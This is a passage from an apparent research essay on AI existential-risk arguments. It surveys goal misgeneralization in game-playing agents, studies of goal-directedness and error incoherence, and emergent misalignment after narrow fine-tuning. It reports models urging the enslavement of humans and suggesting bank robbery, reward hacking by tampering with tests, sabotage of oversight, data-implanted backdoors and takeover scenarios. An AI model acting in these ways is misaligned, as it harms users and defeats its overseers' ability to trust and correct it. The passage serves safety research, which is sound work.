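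Millière said in 2022 that human-level results on ARC and other hard benchmarks, from models like those of the time, would give him pause and might give him more faith in what scale alone could produce. The ARC part of that condition has arguably come true, though he could reply that long reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning are more than the "minimal changes to the architecture" he had in mind. He does not appear to have said publicly whether the ARC results changed his view, so it is unclear whether he still holds the premise. Even if he changed his mind about how far such models can generalize, he might still have other reasons to dismiss existential risk.

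### Closed games and assigned goals

ARC Prize says that saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove a system is AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and nothing changes until the player moves. Many mistakes can also be undone, and the work on imitation learning showed that errors do much less damage when an agent can easily recover from them. A system trying to take over an organization would face people who notice and respond, and some of its mistakes would be permanent. Astra's score is good evidence that a network-based system can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world, but much weaker evidence about how one would handle an unfamiliar situation like that takeover attempt.

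The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether a model has goals of its own. *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it measures and says that an agent must choose its target partly through its "own intrinsic drive". In practice, the prompt has already told the model to win, and the model only has to discover what counts as winning. It can do that and then play to win without acquiring a lasting interest in the game.

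Still, playing the games is goal pursuit in the sense that matters for the third premise, since the model adjusts its behaviour to bring about a particular outcome. If a model can pursue an assigned goal in an unfamiliar game, it is hard to see why unfamiliarity alone would stop it from pursuing a goal that training had instilled by accident. Researchers could test for such a goal by removing the instruction to win and building games with several possible endings. If the model steered towards the same kind of ending in game after game without being asked to, that would be some evidence that it already had such a goal.

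## What it takes to pursue a goal coherently

The third premise, that pursuing a goal coherently takes competence in the situation at hand, is hard to judge because people use "pursuing a goal" to mean several things that require different amounts of competence. A situation can also be new as a whole even though everything the system has to do in it is routine.

### Aimed behaviour, represented outcomes and steady aims

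In the weakest sense, a system pursues a goal if its behaviour tends to bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough of them, it could reliably tidy a house. But the machine has no process for working out how to make a house tidy, so Grace would not expect it to find new ways to do so or to pursue that outcome reliably in unfamiliar circumstances.

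A system could instead represent the outcome internally and choose actions that it predicts will lead to that outcome, as in the definition from Ngo and colleagues. If somebody moved the furniture, such a system could plan a new route, provided its predictions were still accurate. But the representation has to guide the system's choices. A language model that summarizes a war novel presumably represents the fall of a city without having that as a goal.

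To pursue a goal coherently, a system needs to keep the same aim across situations and over long tasks, as well as plan towards an outcome. A system that can plan might still work towards one outcome for an hour and then drift to another, or aim at different things depending on how somebody phrases a request.

The risk argument depends on this consistency because a takeover would require a long series of actions that work toward the same outcome as circumstances change. The argument does not strictly require the system to represent that outcome internally, since a large enough table matching situations to actions could produce the same behavior. But the table would need entries for the situations a takeover involves, and ordinary training would supply few, if any. In practice, the argument relies on an internal representation of the outcome to explain how a system could keep pursuing a goal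 in unfamiliar situations.

It is harder to say how consistent the aim must be. Grace notes that utility maximization, always choosing whatever scores best on one fixed scale, would make a large class of goals dangerous, because almost any resource helps raise the score. Perfect maximization is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. Grace puts real systems on a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, and says that humans may not be very far along it but already seem enough like utility maximizers to be alarming. People get distracted and contradict themselves, yet some have organized coups, so danger doesn't require perfect consistency. Grace also guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing something more like the reflex machine, but added that the systems of the time were not the concern.

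### Which parts have to be familiar

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, wrote that if gradient descent trained a model, "its behavior can only be intelligent when it is exercised on the training distribution". His claim seems to favour the objection. Gradient descent improves only what affects the loss, so it would not make a part of the network good at anything if that part never did anything in training.

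An online question, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, turned this into a conjecture about agents trained with an aligned loss function, meaning one that rewards what the developers really want. If a situation is too far out of distribution for such an agent to be aligned, the conjecture goes, the agent won't act intelligently there either. If that were true, capability would always fail at least as early as alignment, and the objection depends on this. The questioner found the conjecture plausible but raised a difficulty. An agent might have subcomponents that are good at specific tasks, and a situation could be unfamiliar to the agent as a whole but familiar to each of them.

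Christiano replied, "I definitely don't believe this!" He still thought that any working machinery must have been active during training, and that in some sense it does the same thing afterwards. But he argued that this doesn't mean it will pursue the same goal in a new situation, or any goal related to the loss function.

The questioner's example was a soldier agent that defects to another army but keeps its fighting skills. Suppose training rewards the agent for helping its own army, whose soldiers always wear blue, against an enemy that always wears red. One part of the network recognizes people and terrain, another moves and shoots, and a third picks targets by the colour of their uniforms. All three run in every training battle, so gradient descent improves them all. Then the two armies swap uniforms. Every part works as before, so the agent fights skilfully for the other side. *Goal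 Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports failures of this kind in experiments with simple game-playing agents.

If the battle moved underwater instead, the agent's movement and aim would probably fail, and the conjecture would be right about that case. Christiano's original claim also sets a real limit. A soldier that had never negotiated in training could not defect by striking a secret deal with the enemy, because nothing would have trained the machinery for it. (A language model is in a different position, since its training text is full of negotiation.)

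A novelty detector might not detect the swapped uniforms. One commenter proposed shutting a system down whenever a learned compressor compresses its input poorly. A factory robot that opened an emergency exit into bright daylight would then shut down. Another commenter replied that images of a new machine on the factory floor might compress well enough to be classed as familiar, yet the machine could still lead the robot to do the wrong thing.

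Aim and skill are most clearly separate in a system with a distinct planning component. A comment on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* considers a planner that uses a learned rating of outcomes. The commenter expects that if the rating breaks in an unfamiliar situation, the planner will still coherently pursue some bizarre goal, but allows that some broken ratings might be too erratic to follow. PlaNet, the agent described earlier, has roughly this structure. It would steer efficiently towards the wrong outcome if only its model of reward failed, but would struggle to reach any outcome if its model of how actions change the world failed.

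So the third premise is true if "competence in the situation at hand" means that the machinery the system relies on still works there. The second premise must then be that a catastrophe would require machinery that training never exercised or that would break down in the new conditions. That is a much stronger claim than the observation that no training set contains a successful takeover.

### What a robust agent has to know

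Pursuing a goal coherently requires, among other things, knowing what actions will do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent cannot do well under a large enough range of changes without such knowledge. Their theorem concerns causal models, which describe how intervening on some things would change the probabilities of others.

One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. A simplified version shows how the proof works. Suppose a doctor has to guess whether each patient has an infection, and 80% of untreated patients do. In the new ward, a randomly chosen fraction q of patients has taken a drug that always cures it. The infected share is then 0.8 × (1 − q), which falls below half once q exceeds 0.375. A doctor who makes the best guess for every value of q must switch from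 "infected" to "not infected" at that point, so an observer who sees where the switch happens can work out the 80%. By repeating this with changes to other variables, an observer can reconstruct which things cause which, and how strongly.

The theorem covers almost all decision problems of a certain type. An agent that always chooses optimally reveals the exact causal model of everything that affects its score. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, but it is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt point out that coping with unannounced changes is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment that determines its score. This assumption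 excludes most of what an agent does over time, but *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension that drops it and holds "even under mediation".

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, changed the goal instead of the environment. Their agent receives a sequence of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. An observer who can query the agent's choices can estimate P with

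error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The observer offers the agent two incompatible sequences of subgoals and learns from its choice which one is more achievable. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for 50 subgoals and 0.02 for 1,000. A second theorem shows that an agent that only has to produce the right next state may need no such model.

The authors also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents handled longer sequences.

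The assumptions are restrictive here too. The agent observes everything, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. The theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this work with theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

Both sides can use these results, because they show what a robust agent must know but not whether training can supply it. Richens and Everitt note that data from a single distribution generally can't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X without further assumptions, so a network that only observes may never learn what it needs. The 2025 bound is also loose for rare events. With 50 subgoals and the same δ, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.007, nearly seven times the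 probability. An agent could therefore be good at its usual goals and know almost nothing about the rare events a takeover might depend on.

Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any goal defined over the same variables. If developers build an agent that pursues their goals well in unfamiliar conditions, its causal knowledge would also serve a goal they did not intend.

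Some evidence also suggests that a network's internal model can work outside its training data. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

### How fully language models pursue a given goal

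A system can aim steadily at an outcome and still be bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking how much of its ability a model actually uses:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Suppose random choices give 15 cm, full use of the model's ability gives 17 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the 2 cm it could have gained over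 random choices. A model that measured badly could still score 1 by making full use of the ability it had.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

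Models did better in a task where the software replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made nearly full use of their abilities there, so disruption alone did not stop them from working towards the goal. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

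However, stacking blocks is a familiar activity, and the researchers measured only goals that they stated in the prompt. They left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a broader test that alters the environment in controlled ways, gives agents several goals at once, and examines their internal representations. This test better fits the risk argument, which depends on agents representing an outcome that continues to guide their behaviour when conditions change.

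### Random errors on long tasks

The best evidence for doubting that current models would sustain an unintended goal has nothing to do with unfamiliar data. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same models on the same tasks many times and split their average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of mean squared error due to variance. Suppose the target is 0. A system that lands on 10 every time has a mean squared error of 100, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A system that lands on −2 half the time and 14 the other half also has a mean squared error of 100. But its average is 6, so bias contributes 36 and variance 64, and its error-incoherence is 0.64.

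The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more random. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

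The effect of model size was mixed. In larger Qwen3 models, a smaller share of the errors on easy questions was random, while on the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers got closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. They seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it through a long sequence of steps.

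These findings support a version of the objection that doesn't depend on the claim that networks only interpolate. If a network's mistakes on long, hard tasks don't consistently lead toward the same outcome, they won't amount to the pursuit of an unintended goal, even in situations well inside the training distribution. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

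They suggest that random errors accumulate unless something corrects them, much as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis of imitation. They also argue that optimizers of a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. The second argument is weaker, because training does not pick systems at random, and a dangerous system would only need to approximate an optimizer.

### What the random share leaves out

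Critics mostly object to how *The Hot Mess of AI* measures incoherence. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. (The conference abstract says "incoherence" where the revised paper says "error-incoherence".) The difference between the two meanings matters a great deal for sabotage. Suppose an agent does its job faithfully in 80% of runs and skilfully sabotages it in the rest. If a faithful run scores 0 and a sabotaged one scores 1, the average is 0.2, so bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16. The error-incoherence is 80%, although every act of sabotage was perfectly directed. If the agent sabotaged only one run in 100, the figure would be 99%.

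Random error can also fall while its share of total error rises. If bias² drops from 36 to 4 while variance drops from 64 to 16, error-incoherence rises from 0.64 to 0.8, but the system has become much more reliable. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed to the research organization METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Agents could hardly have made that progress if random errors still made them fail as quickly as before.

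*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the experiment on reasoning length does not prove the paper's conclusion. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the randomness. A model may instead write more because it has lost track of the problem. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but says that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes. If so, developers may be able to remove some of them easily.

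One way to make a model's answers more consistent is to average several attempts. In a test with o4-mini, averaging the answers from E attempts cut the variance to about 1/E of the original and left the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent in the real world usually can't reset events and try again. But an agent can still draft and compare several plans before it takes an irreversible step.

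Greater ability might also make up for inconsistency. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, had earlier suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* concludes that high intelligence may therefore offset low coherence. On an arbitrary scale, a system with a capability of 10 that applies half of it coherently would have an effective capability of about 5, compared with about 3.6 for a system with a capability of 4 that applies 90%.

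The most serious limitation is that the tasks had clear targets, such as correct answers and passing software tests. Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing, but the risk argument is about cases where it has. They write that the bias from a badly specified objective could come to dominate as other errors shrink, and they recommend more research on that problem. Their results are a reason to doubt that a model will drift into a steady wrong goal by accident, but they provide much less evidence about a model whose training rewarded such a goal.

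## Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement-learning agents

If the objection is right, a network with an unintended goal will lose its skills in an unfamiliar situation before it can get far towards that goal. Researchers have tested this in simple video games, where they can change one feature of the environment after training and watch what the agent does. In several games, the agents kept their skills and used them to pursue an unintended goal.

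### Defining the failure

Suppose developers train an agent to earn a reward R, and it earns plenty until its environment changes. In a paper first released in 2021 and published in 2022, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as the case where the agent then earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. In capability misgeneralization, the agent earns little of R and doesn't act capably towards any other goal either.

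"Appears to optimize" needs a test, because somebody can always invent a reward that fits an agent's behaviour. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. The first, p_agent(τ), is the probability of that path averaged over agents that pursue various rewards. The second, p_device(τ), is its probability averaged over fixed rules for reacting to whatever is in front of the agent. A policy, meaning the agent's way of choosing actions, has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average over its paths in the new environment,

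p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The researchers tried this method on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent had produced a path leading straight to the square where the goal used to be, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the video games the researchers had to judge from the agents' behaviour.

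*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour in the new setting must fit a goal other than the intended one, but the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning or prompting would get it to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the other goal internally. A more recent formal definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), also requires the agent to retain its capabilities. The boundary between an agent's goals and its capabilities is not perfectly sharp. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that evaluating a target is itself a skill, since the agent has to work out whether and how it could reach it.

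One agent that Shah and colleagues studied shows both capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization. It moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. In training, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent's capabilities failed to generalize when the researchers turned its view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Its goal misgeneralized when they left the view alone but substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the penalties.

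### The coin, the cheese and the keys

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels of this kind, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

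An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the number of coins collected can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose at random among three rightward moves. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

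In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers later placed it at random, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They also varied the cheese's position during training within a region around that corner, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In another version of the maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The training didn't distinguish colour from shape, so this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines.

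In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. At test the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless, but the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

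### Monsters, trees and needless questions

Some of Shah and colleagues' examples have little to do with navigation. In one, an agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Training games lasted 25 steps, with monsters present almost throughout. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which created a situation unfamiliar from training, and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

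Another agent was rewarded for chopping down trees and kept learning throughout. New trees appeared more often when more were standing. The researchers' formula made the chance of a new tree about 9% with one tree left and one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilful, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

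The third example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample conversations in which a computer evaluated expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking for their values. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when a user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had told it. Its arithmetic was correct, and its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The examples in the prompt served as training, since nobody had changed Gopher's parameters for this task.

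These were early demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show little about how often it happens. The bot-following agent is better evidence on that point, because it came from a separate project and nobody built it to fail.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built new versions of the cheese and key games and found the same failures, even when a small share of the training levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

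Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and gave many of them a second stage of training with a different object. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, some with shapes that had never appeared in training.

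Brown and Young tested whether agents chose consistently between new pairs of objects, since nothing in the agents' training determined how they should choose. They used the 108 agents that had trained with only one object in the maze at a time. For each agent, they gave every object a score, using the method that produces chess ratings. If one object scores 2 and another scores 1, the agent should choose the first about 73% of the time. They fitted the scores to some of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices on the rest. The higher-scoring object was the more frequent choice in 89.73% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents' behaviour outside their training distribution was therefore orderly, although these were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes.

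### What the experiments refute

Christiano had already rejected the claim that competence and the intended aim must fail together, and the experiments refute it. One clear counterexample is enough, and the bot-following agent and the CoinRun agents each provide one.

These experiments don't refute the first premise. The CoinRun agents had trained on 100,000 levels, and the test levels contained the usual kinds of monsters and platforms. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues list such variety in training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because agents without it tend to memorize sequences of moves that stop working when anything changes. The agents learned to deal with obstacles in general because the obstacles varied during training. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so nothing in training distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end.

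### Habit or goal

A defender of the interpolation view can reply that these shifts are tiny. The coin moved, but everything around it was familiar, and an agent with a fixed habit of going right would behave the same way without a goal.

The CoinRun experiments support this reply quite well. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an early account of the experiments, jbkjr and Langosco suggest that the agent learned "move right" because it is a simple rule about actions. Armstrong and colleagues' random rightward policy did almost as well as their trained agent, which they found jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues also tried an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The part of the network that estimates future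 reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the agent wasn't heading for the positions with the highest estimated reward.

The other games are harder to explain as a habit of moving in one direction. The maze generator produces mazes with only one route between any two squares, so the way to the top right corner often leads left or down for a while. The yellow gem could be anywhere, and the bot's route changed from game to game. A defender of the interpolation view could still describe the agents as following more complicated habits, such as "approach yellow things". The orderly preferences Brown and Young found fit that description too, since an agent with a steady attraction to crosses would rank objects consistently without planning.

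Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of a maze agent to see what guided it. The agent had trained with cheese placed anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. This looks like a reaction to nearby cheese, which favours the habit reading.

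However, the researchers also found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised one of the 32,768 activations in that part of the network, the mouse often went to the corresponding area of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The network apparently used a stored location as a destination and worked out the moves separately, at least in part. If it had only a habit of going up and right, there would have been no destination to edit. The researchers couldn't send the mouse everywhere, and it sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored cheese.

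Another answer is that the mechanism doesn't matter. Shah and colleagues' definition covers only behaviour, and a system that competently brings about a bad outcome does the same damage whether it acts from habit or from a plan. I think this is right about harm in situations like those in the experiments, but it isn't enough for the whole risk argument, because people would resist a takeover, and a system running on habit might not find another way once they had blocked its usual one. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate that a model has learned an internal optimization process. A more informative experiment would block the agent's usual route and leave open a kind of detour that training never required, because finding it would take more than repeating a habit.

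The defender is also right that the shifts are small, so the experiments don't show agents pursuing goals far from their training data. But the objection assumes that an agent will lose its competence before a wrong goal can matter, and moving a coin was enough to expose a wrong goal while the agent was still competent. If the defender counts the altered levels as interpolation, then an agent can pursue an unintended goal while interpolating. The defender would then have to show that no catastrophe could happen that close to the training data.

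### More varied training

The problem is easy to fix in CoinRun. If some training levels have the coin in a random place, an agent that always runs to the end misses rewards, so training reinforces going for the coin instead. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then collected coins placed anywhere.

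Including a few training levels that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one isn't always enough for an agent to learn the right one. In two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the two. In the third, 1% was enough. They also prove that a small share can fail. Suppose scores on each level run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal everywhere then scores at most α below the best possible average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of that average, and α is no larger than ε, the wrong goal can survive. With α at 1% and ε at 2%, for instance, an agent with the wrong goal can score well enough for training to stop. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the CoinRun result shows that training may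 find the right goal anyway.

The proposed solution is to train more on levels with high regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. A mouse that runs to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so the algorithm keeps bringing back levels like that. An ideal version of this method provably avoids goal misgeneralization across all the levels it can choose from. The best practical version was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it needed the best achievable score for every level. When it estimated those scores instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

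Researchers disagree about whether such remedies would work in real-world systems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train a system in situations where the goals call for different behaviour, and can reward the right behaviour there. They expect the method to improve as AI advances, because a more capable system should be better at finding such situations. Shah and colleagues are more doubtful that developers can anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety, since training always leaves many features of the world fixed. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings wherever she preferred, and it kept pushing restaurants on her after the pandemic began. Few developers would have thought to include a pandemic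 in the training data. A real opportunity to escape human control would be even harder to include, because developers can safely offer only an imitation of one.

The wrong kind of variety in training could make matters worse. Ngo and colleagues, cited by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, warn that methods that make skills more robust without correcting the goal leave a system better able to pursue the wrong one. Variety added late in training may also fail to remove an earlier goal. Brown and Young found that what agents learned to value in the first stage of training persisted after the second, and that valuing one feature of an object made them slower to value another. This is only a hint, because their second stage introduced a new goal instead of more varied levels.

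Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their agent explored 50 of the altered CoinRun levels without receiving reward, and their algorithm produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company where two of the authors work, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check. The method also requires the agent to explore the new situation while its mistakes there cannot yet do serious harm.

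## How narrow training changes the conduct of language models

Unlike the game-playing agents, which were trained only on their games, a language model is first trained on a vast amount of human writing. Further training on one narrow task can change its behaviour in conversations that have nothing to do with the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The model's output then included calls to enslave humans and malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

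Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a separate failure, because the model misbehaves on a much wider range of prompts than its training data covered.

### Controls and rates

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two of the original control conditions. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the change, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational. Because the educational examples also contained insecure code, the change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the writer's intentions as well as on the code itself. The change was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

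Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues measured the effect in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned a second copy on good answers from the same field. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and another model graded the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after the harmful training.

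| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

After training on good answers, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

The harmful training also made the models somewhat less capable. Incoherent answers became more common in all 12 cases and reached 18% in two. But coherent misaligned answers outnumbered incoherent ones in every case, so capability misgeneralization was not the main failure.

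These percentages are less exact than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that measured rates shift substantially when researchers grade the same answers with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect more brittle than earlier papers implied. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples had at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers removed those differences, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A change of judge can't easily explain the large contrast with benign training, but 25% is not a stable property of a model.

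### Bad advice, reward hacking and reframing

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. All eight datasets produced broad misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones.

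Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also used reinforcement learning. They rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. This rules out the simple explanation that the fine-tuned models had merely copied a malicious writer's style from thousands of sample answers. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so they infer that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

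A more realistic worry is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check its program. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not make a model broadly misaligned. Anthropic researchers reported a broader effect in a November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training. Vetter and colleagues cite that study as evidence that badly specified rewards can cause emergent misalignment. They also cite later work by Betley's group on "weird generalization". In some of those cases, harmless-looking data implanted a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

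One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, keeps the bad behaviour in training but adds an instruction that asks for it. Developers then leave the instruction out when they use the model. A model that cheats on request is following instructions, so training should be less likely to strengthen a general tendency to cheat. The control with educational code is consistent with this explanation. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, in which case a model might pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when the right cue appears.

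### A persona learned in pretraining

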